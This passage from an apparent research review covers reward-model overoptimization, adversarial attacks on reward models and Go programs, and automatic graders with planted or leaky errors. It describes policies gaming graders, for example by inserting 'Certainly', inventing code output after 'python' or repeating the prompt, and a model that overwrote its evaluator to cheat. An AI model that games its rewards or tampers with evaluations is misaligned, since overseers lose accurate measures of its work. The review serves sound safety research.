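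These fits support the shape of the curve more than the theory behind it. Each curve had two free parameters, so the fits can't show whether the ceiling is in the right place. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.0 nats. If p were 1, that divergence would have been the limit for all but the smallest datasets, and extra comparisons would have stopped helping early on. The gold scores kept rising with more comparisons, so either p was effectively much smaller or the reward models learned much less from their labels than the theory allows. The gold scores for individual prompts also weren't exactly normally distributed.

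The experiment's main weakness for studying data variety is that the amount and variety of data rose together as M grew. Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons per prompt and added prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The experiment therefore can't show what 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would have achieved, although coverage error gives reason to expect much less.

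### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization still occurs when the policy is trained directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimization and related methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using three of these methods and seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 judge the models' summaries against human-written ones.

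With all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as its KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, though a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula.

When the penalty was weak, most policies performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse, even though they were still seeing new comparisons. In these methods, each comparison both informs the policy and moves it further from its starting point, so training longer on more data also applies more optimization pressure. Developers who add data may need to strengthen the penalty or stop early to benefit from it.

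Model size mattered much more than policy size had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and showed overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or none with one of the methods. The two findings are compatible because here the policy also serves as the reward model. The comparisons determine how probable each response becomes relative to the starting policy, and that ratio acts as an implicit reward. A larger model therefore helps in the same way a larger reward model did in the earlier experiments. Smaller models also relied more on length, a simple feature that is easy to extrapolate wrongly. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the overoptimization.

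Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that the data don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contain one vote for A over B, one for B over A, and nothing about C. If the starting policy gave A and B equal probability, the training loss is lowest whenever their probabilities stay equal. The loss is therefore the same whether A, B and C have probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 percent or 1, 1 and 98 percent, so training can move almost all the probability to C, which nobody has judged. More votes between A and B would leave C just as unconstrained, whereas a single vote between A and C would start to fix the problem. In their small artificial task with one comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

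They also found no visible relation, within each model size, between how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences and how good the policy was. This is another reason to doubt that held-out accuracy can show how far it is safe to optimize.

### Fresh judgements of the policy's own outputs

If β reflects lost coverage, a developer can restore the coverage by pausing, collecting judgements of what the policy now produces, and training a new reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total over k rounds is:

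R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round covering the same distance is βd log k. Fresh judgements therefore help most when the reward model loses coverage quickly and the policy has to travel far. They don't change the α term, so they don't recover the loss from random error.

When the total distance is fixed, each extra round adds less than the last. Compared with one round, two rounds add 0.69βd, three add 1.10βd and four add 1.39βd. If the developer instead runs every round to its own peak, the formula implies that k rounds gain k times as much as one, which can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds but left testing this to others.

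In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of its answers. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

The reward models became more accurate with each round, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence if each round's training restarted from the original policy. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in all of them.

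Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, but by the fourth round that meant four times as much data. Training each reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons is a better test of coverage because it keeps the amount of data fixed. This also improved greatly on the first round, so the improvement must have come from labels that better matched what the optimized policy produced.

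Starting each round from the previous round's policy, the approach closest to Gao and colleagues' calculation, worked badly. Once a policy had overoptimized, it rarely recovered, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long optimization reducing the variety of the policy's outputs, which leaves later rounds little to improve. The calculation also assumes short rounds that divide the distance between them, whereas these rounds continued past the peak. Once outputs have visibly deteriorated, a developer will probably do better to return to the starting policy and keep the new labels than to train the damaged policy further.

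The clearest evidence that the variety of data matters separately from its amount comes from human labels. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two 52-billion-parameter policies trained in the same way on equal numbers of comparisons. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model. The other had about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from a model that used best-of-n (usually best-of-16), and 15,000 from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

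Aouad and colleagues' theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the developer picks pairs without any information about their rewards. Comparisons of a trained policy's outputs break that assumption, because earlier labels have already steered the policy towards better responses. The theorem also treats every response's reward as independent, so finding one good response does not help find another. Real responses resemble each other, so a policy can use what it has learned to produce better candidates for the next round of labelling. The slow growth in the table may therefore understate the benefit of well-chosen labels.

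The instructions given to people labelling fresh data also matter. For its harmlessness data, Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful of two responses. Early policies learned to give exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the upper edge of the data, where the reward model had seen few examples. Collecting more comparisons this way would have added few good examples there, because each conversation continued from the more harmful response. The researchers planned to have workers choose the best response instead, so that the data would include thoughtful ways to decline a request.

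### When people supply the labels

All the gold-model experiments treat the evaluator as always correct by design. The fitted curves, the 24 percent figure and the benefit of fresh rounds therefore show only how well a policy can satisfy its evaluator, including any biases the evaluator has.

The rise and fall also appears when people judge the outputs, so it isn't an artefact of using a gold model. Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

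"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also optimized against ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the learned reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from a model trained only on examples. On summaries from the policy trained on human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance, while the learned reward models agreed with labellers 62 percent of the time. More comparisons could improve the learned reward models but not ROUGE, which doesn't learn from comparisons.

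In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared three sources of labels for 10,000 instructions: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. In each case, the same kind of judge supplied the labels and evaluated the policies. Quality rose and then fell with the crowdworkers and the simulated pool, but it didn't fall with the single GPT-4 prompt over the range they tested.

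The difference probably comes from how consistent the labels were. Measured against a majority vote, single labels had an average error of 0.35 for humans, 0.43 for the simulated pool with flipped labels and 0.1 for GPT-4. Noisy labels give the reward model more errors that the policy can exploit, so part of the overoptimization in the human data came from sampling error, which more labels per comparison would reduce.

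Crowdworkers still rated the policy trained on GPT-4's more consistent labels below the one trained on human labels. It won 50 percent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, against 55 percent for the policy trained on human labels and 44 percent for the starting policy. A developer who used GPT-4 both to label the data and to judge the policies would have seen no overoptimization and no sign of this shortfall.

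When people both provide the training preferences and judge the results, the evaluation also misses the mistakes they share. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators in Dubois and colleagues' experiments favoured longer answers, and best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. To the extent that the raters overvalued length, the evaluation counted padding as improvement.

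Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, then optimized a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training and later diverged, though larger reward models were more robust. This method can detect overoptimization without new labels. Like an ensemble, however, it misses mistakes that its reward models share, and both models here learned from comparisons made by the same workers.

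Those workers shared at least one bias. They often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful, but it didn't expect them to check many facts. As with the invented citations, more comparisons from the same workers would not have corrected this bias.

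## Adversarial robustness: does data or scale remove the errors an optimizer searches for?

Fresh judgements correct the mistakes that a policy has already found, but a reward model may contain many others. Researchers in *adversarial robustness*, a model's ability to give correct answers on inputs designed to fool it, study whether more data or larger models remove such mistakes. Much of this work concerns image classifiers. An attacker changes the pixels in a picture of a horse so slightly that people still see a horse, but the classifier labels it as something else.

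### Rare errors and long searches

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two error rates. The standard error, an average-case measure, is the share of ordinary inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The robust error, a worst-case measure, is the share for which at least one permitted change to the input would make the classifier wrong. A classifier can have a standard error near zero and a robust error near 100 percent, because the inputs that fool it can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every ordinary input.

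Graders can have the same problem. Suppose a grader gives an undeserved top score to one output in a million and scores the rest correctly. An ordinary test would almost certainly miss the error. But in a training run of 10,000 steps with 500 outputs each, the grader scores five million outputs. If these resemble the test outputs, the chance that at least one gets an undeserved top score is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^5,000,000, or 99.3 percent.

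| Outputs scored | Chance of an error at one in a million | Chance of an error at one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 5 million | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| 500 million | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

If better data made the errors a hundred times rarer, a search a hundred times as long would find one just as reliably. The protection looks even weaker when measured by KL divergence from the starting policy. A policy that produces only errors has moved 13.8 nats if they were one in a million of the starting policy's outputs, and 18.4 nats, only 4.6 more, if they were one in 100 million.

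### Does a policy in training act like an attacker?

Training by reward makes high-scoring outputs more common whether or not they deserve their scores, so searching for high scores also means searching for the grader's mistakes. This search can use more compute than training the grader. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used about 32 GPU-hours to train a conventional reward model and 192 to train a policy against it.

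But a policy has disadvantages that many attackers don't. Attackers of image classifiers often use the classifier's internal calculations to choose which pixels to change, whereas policy training normally uses only the scores. The policy also starts from ordinary outputs, and training can't reinforce an error that the policy never produces. Even if a one-in-a-million error turns up once, a single update may not make it common enough to turn up again. Errors are much easier to find when a series of small increases in score leads to them. The spinning robot arm in the section on shortcuts earned slightly more for each increase in speed, so training could reach extreme speeds step by step.

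Bukharin and colleagues tested how much these handicaps matter. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label comparisons and trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the labels. They then compared two ways of finding a reward model's mistakes:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning, continued for three times as many steps as gave the best policy.
- An adversary, also trained by reinforcement learning. It earned reward for responses that scored well on the target reward model and badly on a second one, which had learned from the same comparisons in a different order.

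An attack succeeded if the target model scored a response above an ordinary one but the gold model scored it below. On test prompts, the overtrained policy succeeded 7.6 percent of the time and the adversary 100 percent. Under a stricter standard, which required a gold score far below that of ordinary responses, the overtrained policy succeeded 1.3 percent of the time and the adversary still 100 percent. Many of the overtrained policy's responses were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

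Both policies started from the same language model and learned only from scores, so neither of those limits can be what protected the reward model from the ordinary policy. The adversary could use a second reward model to find where the first was probably wrong. The ordinary policy had no second model to use, and it could also raise its score by writing better answers. This comparison probably understates the danger from long training runs, because the overtrained policy was trained for only 150 steps.

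The researchers also attacked three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, and asked people to judge the results. The adversary succeeded in 79 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 18 to 24 percent for ordinary overtraining. Each model had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and another gave high scores to text without punctuation.

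Ordinary training is a weaker search for errors than a deliberate attack, but what a policy learns from exploiting one error might help it exploit others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a policy that learned to exploit a reward model on coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although nothing in its training directly rewarded sycophancy.

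### What more data does for image classifiers

Schmidt and colleagues proved that worst-case accuracy can require far more data than average-case accuracy. In their simplest model, each input is a list of d numbers, made by adding random noise to its class's hidden pattern. There are two classes, and one's pattern is the other's with every sign reversed.

Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers, the pattern consists of +1s and −1s, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A classifier can use a single labelled example as a template. It multiplies each number in a new input by the matching number in the template, adds the products, and uses the sign of the total to pick a class. The 10,000 weak signals add up, so the classifier is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

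If an attacker shifts every number by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise, accuracy falls to just under 50 percent. The template contains far more noise than pattern. On ordinary inputs the effects of that noise mostly cancel, but the attacker can choose the direction of each shift so that the effects add up. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the template and brings accuracy under the same attack back above 99.9 percent.

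If the noise grows with the fourth root of d, the length of each list, one example is enough for good average-case accuracy at any d, but worst-case accuracy against shifts of a fixed size requires a number of examples proportional to √d. No learning algorithm can reduce that number by more than a logarithmic factor. This is sampling error in the terms used earlier, so more data of the same kind fixes it. The result shows that a sampling error too small to matter on average can still be large enough for an optimizer to exploit.

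The need for more examples depends on the type of data and the model. In a second example, where the original inputs were all +1 or −1, linear classifiers again needed many more examples. Rounding each altered number back to +1 or −1 removed that need.

The researchers saw a similar gap on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network classified about 87 percent of new images correctly, but only 47 percent under attack. It withstood attacks on its training images almost perfectly, which suggested that it had overfitted and needed more training images.

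Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 unlabelled images to a set of 50,000 labelled ones. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to guess labels for the rest, and then trained a second classifier on attacked versions of all the images, a method called *adversarial training*. Accuracy under attack rose to 62.5 percent, from 55.4 percent for adversarial training without the extra images. A classifier trained on the same enlarged dataset without attacks scored 96.4 percent on ordinary images and 0 percent under attack. The extra data therefore improved accuracy under attack only when the training also targeted robustness to attacks.

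The labels contributed little. On photographs of house numbers, 531,000 extra images raised accuracy under attack from 75.3 to 86.0 percent with guessed labels and to 86.4 percent with true ones. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also reports that unlabelled images gave over 95 percent of the improvement that labelled ones did. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains this by splitting robust error into two parts. Only the first, which measures whether the classifier's answer is right, depends on labels. The second measures whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly.

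This approach is harder to apply to reward models. A slight change to a picture's pixels should not change its class, so developers know the correct label for the altered picture without asking anyone. But changing a single word can make a correct answer wrong, so a person or a program has to judge which changes matter.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models, more data at first widens the accuracy gap between adversarially trained classifiers and ordinary ones. The source of the data also matters. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) describes settings in which images from outside the original domain improved robustness more than images from within it.

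### A ceiling for robust classifiers

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far scale could take CIFAR-10 classifiers. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the results with this formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. Both E and B were larger when the synthetic images looked less like real ones, so more realistic images lowered this remaining loss and helped the network approach it faster.

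Choosing the network and dataset sizes based on these results produced 73.7 percent accuracy under attack, about 3 points above the previous record. Accuracy was 47 percent in 2018. Training data had since grown by a factor of thousands, though larger networks and better methods also contributed to the improvement. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90 percent. Even with unlimited data, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

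To find out what the last 10 percent consisted of, three of the researchers tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. If people could classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object hard to recognize or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Part of the network's measured error therefore came from invalid labels, which more training data would not fix. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's score to 79.5 percent and the human average to 96.5 percent, which still left a gap of 17 points.

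Other vision models show similarly slow returns to data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks included patterned masks, blurring and changes of artistic style, and were not tailored to each model. On average, they succeeded about 3.2 percentage points less often against models with ten times as much training data. At that pace, cutting the success rate from 30 percent to 15 would take roughly 50,000 times as much data. The success rate was 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. These are only correlations, and models with more data also tended to be larger.

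Careful selection of images seemed to matter more than their number. The most robust model, from the DINOv2 family, was trained on a curated dataset, and models trained on about 155 times as much web data were nearly as robust. Training on varied attacks helped within limits. A network trained on images covered by patterned masks coped better with new patterns but not with new colours.

### Larger language models

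*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested two families of models, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as recognizing spam or telling which of two responses people preferred. The attacks added a short string of text to each input.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly reports that scaling up a model increases the compute needed to attack it but does not necessarily improve its robustness by the same amount.

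Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90 percent to under 20, and further rounds brought it below 5. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power overall.

At every model size, when defenders doubled the compute they spent on adversarial training, attackers could still keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs. If the attacker's compute grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, a hundredfold increase in defence would require only a tenfold increase in attack. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that models larger than those they tested could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

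Larger models were also better at resisting somewhat unfamiliar attacks. After training on attacks that added text at the end of an input, they resisted fairly well when the text was added slightly earlier. But no model reliably resisted text added at the very beginning, so even the larger models had learned a defence tied to the kind of attack in their training data.

### Go programs that lost to new attacks

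Go is a useful test case because its reward has no evaluator error. A program can count the final score exactly, and self-play provides a practically unlimited supply of correctly scored games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won over 97 percent of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play far better than any human. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and even amateurs could beat it.

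The researchers' first adversary made KataGo end the game too early. They blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which found a worse weakness. Against the second adversary, KataGo failed to detect the danger to a large ring of its own stones until it was too late to save them. Human experts could learn this strategy and use it to beat several Go programs.

KataGo's developer then set a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, to start from positions like those in the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training with 8 percent of the compute used for the defence, the adversary won 92 percent of games with a slight variation on its old strategy.

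Tseng and colleagues next tried to vary the attacks by alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. After nine rounds, KataGo won nearly every game against the adversaries it had practised against. They then trained a new adversary, using less than 5 percent of the compute used to train the defended KataGo. The new adversary won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched moderately and about 4 percent when KataGo searched eight times as much. The final adversary from the alternating process still won 42 percent of games against a KataGo that searched far more deeply. A third defence, which replaced KataGo's network with one of a different design, also failed.

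Almost all the reliable attacks involved a ring of stones. People find the variations equally easy to defend against once they understand the general idea, but KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning the idea. The games came from several adversaries, but they were still narrow in one respect because each new adversary started from the previous one. In the alternating process, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust, and that developers need faster ways of finding different ones.

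The Go results show that coverage errors can persist despite a huge amount of correct data. But the adversaries were trained specifically to beat one opponent, so the results don't establish that ordinary policy training would find every such error.

### Training reward models on their own failures

Reward models have responded better to adversarial training, at least against the attacks researchers have tried. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the adversary's responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, although in the gold-model experiment the best policy was only slightly better than before. The whole process used three times as much compute as ordinary training.

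Adding more than about 1,000 such responses made the resulting policies worse. The researchers suspect that the responses were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them. Like an ensemble, their method misses errors that its reward models share.

Average accuracy is a poor way to judge this kind of training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), strong adversarial training increased a reward model's loss on ordinary held-out data. Yet policies trained against that model moved less from their starting point, and an AI judge preferred them to policies trained against the original model.

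In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that even if developers keep updating the evaluator as the policy changes, the evaluator and policy may reach a stable state in which exploitation continues but is harder to see. The failure of an old attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless someone has also searched for new ones.

### Fifteen million preferences

*WorldPM*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), is the largest public test of whether more preference data makes reward models harder to fool. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as the better one. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and measured the loss on three kinds of test as the training data grew.

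| Kind of test | What the model had to do | Result with more data |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | Reject well-written answers that were wrong, incomplete or off the topic | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
| Objective questions | Prefer correct answers in areas such as mathematics and code | Loss fell consistently only for the largest model |
| Subjective preferences | Agree with chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Loss levelled off early or rose |

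The first result suggests that many reward models are easy to fool because they were trained on too little data. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They were right about 82 percent of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57 percent when voters had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the pairs where the shorter answer won then rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about the same. The pairs where the shorter answer won were counterexamples to the length shortcut, but the models needed millions of pairs to learn well from them.

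But the deceptive answers came from fixed test sets. Nobody searched for new answers that would fool the 72-billion-parameter model in particular, so the falling loss measures average accuracy on difficult examples. The Go programs also got much better against attacks that were already known.

The subjective results have a different explanation. As the models relied less on length and formatting, they disagreed more with chatbot users and GPT-4, because both tended to favour long, heavily formatted answers. Correcting for style reduced the disagreement, but the results still didn't improve with more data. Training on more Stack Exchange votes can bring a model closer to the judgments of Stack Exchange voters, but other people judge answers differently.

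The researchers also had the reward models choose the best of 256 responses and gave the chosen responses to two AI judges. One judge's instructions called for concise answers, and its scores kept improving until the 72-billion-parameter model had trained on about 10 million pairs. The other judge's instructions did not mention concision, and its scores peaked at 600,000 pairs. The amount of data that seemed to be enough for the same reward models therefore depended heavily on the judge.

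## Automatic graders with systematic errors

A developer can retrain a reward model on the outputs that fooled it. An automatic grader, such as a test suite or an AI judge, scores outputs directly, so its mistakes are evaluator error, and training the policy on more problems doesn't correct them. Random grading errors mostly slow learning, because a policy can't predict them. A *systematic error* is tied to a property of the problem or response, such as its format or a particular word, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

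### Planted errors and fresh problems

Egashira and colleagues tested whether an unlimited supply of new problems protects a policy from a flawed grader. They planted one error at a time in a program that otherwise graded every answer correctly, then trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B against it. The problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with 64 new ones at each of the 500 training steps. The researchers then tested the models on 500 further sums.

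| Planted error | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
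| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic rejections mostly just delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost all correct answers failed at first, but Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo inserted repeated words that confused the language detector, and both went on to improve at arithmetic. A model can only adapt like this if there is another way to give the right answer, so it can't learn from a subject in which the grader rejects every answer. Training can also end before a delayed model catches up, which may explain OLMo's 84.6 percent.

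Wrongly accepting "Certainly" did more harm. Qwen learned to open with the word and then work through the sum, usually correctly. But once nearly every response contained it, they all earned the same reward, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from and progress stalled. The model hadn't become reliable at the sums, but it could still do them. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem, at least one was right 90.0 percent of the time, compared with 91.0 percent after training with the clean grader.

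With "python", the models learned to write code and then invent its output. The sum above equals 79.637, but one response presented a short program and gave its output as −33.054. Given 16 attempts per problem, Qwen solved 4.0 percent of problems after training, down from 86.2 percent before.

Every new arithmetic problem offered the same undeserved reward, so adding more problems couldn't correct either flaw. A larger model, OLMo3-32B, showed the same pattern of delays, stalls and collapse.

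### Predicting a stall or a collapse

Both words earned a free reward, but "Certainly" was compatible with doing the sum and "python" led the models away from it. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a trigger's *conditional advantage*. For each response y, they calculate the advantage A*(y) that it would have under a correct grader, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. The conditional advantage of a trigger t is then:

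C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses that contain t

Suppose two of four responses are correct. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. A trigger's conditional advantage is +1 if it appears only in correct responses, 0 if it appears in one correct and one wrong response, and −1 if it appears only in wrong responses.

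The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a grader that wrongly accepted a different three-token phrase. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5 to 15 percent of responses. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
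| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "Reason step by" came from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "To the result" and "add the first" occur naturally in correct working, so they spread along with correct answers until training stalled. "Let me verify" disappeared, probably because it was too rare to spread before correct answers, which earn the same reward, became common.

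The grader's overall error rate predicts these outcomes poorly because it counts only the mistakes that the starting policy triggers. In one test, the researchers started with a grader that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, then made it accept near misses on only one side. The new grader made fewer errors at the start, but training produced worse results, especially for OLMo. The one-sided errors probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

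The same grader flaw can also affect two policies differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so a grader that accepted that word did it no harm. But a grader that accepted near misses made this model collapse at nearly every tolerance the researchers tried, while it only stalled the other models.

Models also exploit a flaw only if doing so is rewarded reliably enough. When the grader accepted "python" responses 80 percent of the time instead of always, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and at 50 percent the models didn't exploit the flaw at all.

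### What a correct grader adds

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the flawed grader with a correct one on some steps. For flaws that stalled training, using the correct grader on one step in 10 was enough to restore most of the lost progress. For the "python" flaw, training still collapsed at that rate, though a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the correct grader on every second step.

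In most cases the models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The flawed grader then accepted everything and had no further influence, so the models learned only from the correct steps. Their accuracy recovered, but they kept using the trigger.

More verdicts from the flawed grader can't replace those correct steps. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual name for training with automatic graders. They compare two worlds with the same grader. In one, every response the grader accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so it produces identical records in both worlds. Any monitor that reads only those records must therefore raise the alarm equally often in each.

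The same reasoning limits attempts to fix the problem without detecting it. If an adjustment makes some accepted responses rarer, those responses could have been correct. So no method that uses only the training record can guarantee that it will reduce accepted errors without also losing correct answers. The proof doesn't apply to someone who reads the responses and knows the subject, because that person has information that the record lacks.

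To demonstrate the failure, Moya and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite strings of digits according to given rules, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were right. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of responses, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

The researchers then audited some of the accepted responses for correctness. Their method makes the errors caught in audits less likely without changing how fast the overall acceptance rate rises, so correct responses replace the errors. Accuracy reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted response and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them. Real tasks may be harder, because these audits were always right and the errors were all much alike. The researchers had also taught the model to copy the wrong answer in about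 30 percent of its initial examples, which made the flaw easy to find.

### Incomplete test suites

Real graders have flaws that nobody planted. A test suite runs a program on only some inputs, so an incorrect program can pass. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs.

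Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such gaps affect training. The study fixed its main predictions and analysis before collecting the data. Identical copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model trained on the same 250 short Python tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated tests per task. After 400 steps, the original tests had given 8.37 points more reward. But on new tasks, the model trained on them was only 0.20 points worse, and the study ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence.

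Some of the extra reward did go to bad code. An audit of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite found that 47.57 percent were actually wrong. Many of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite hardly changed during training, going from 14.5 percent in the first quarter to 15.2 percent in the last. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other models either, although one of those experiments couldn't rule out a moderate rise.

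The contrast with "Certainly" suggests this is because the policy had no general trick to learn. That word earned a reward on every problem, whereas a gap in one task's tests lets through particular mistakes on that task. In the largest persistent leak, all 55 wrong programs were different, and untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake.

Zhang limits the result to small models, short tasks and short training runs. An agent that can alter its own evaluation can use the same trick on any task. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9 percent of responses and solving 1.2 percent of the problems.

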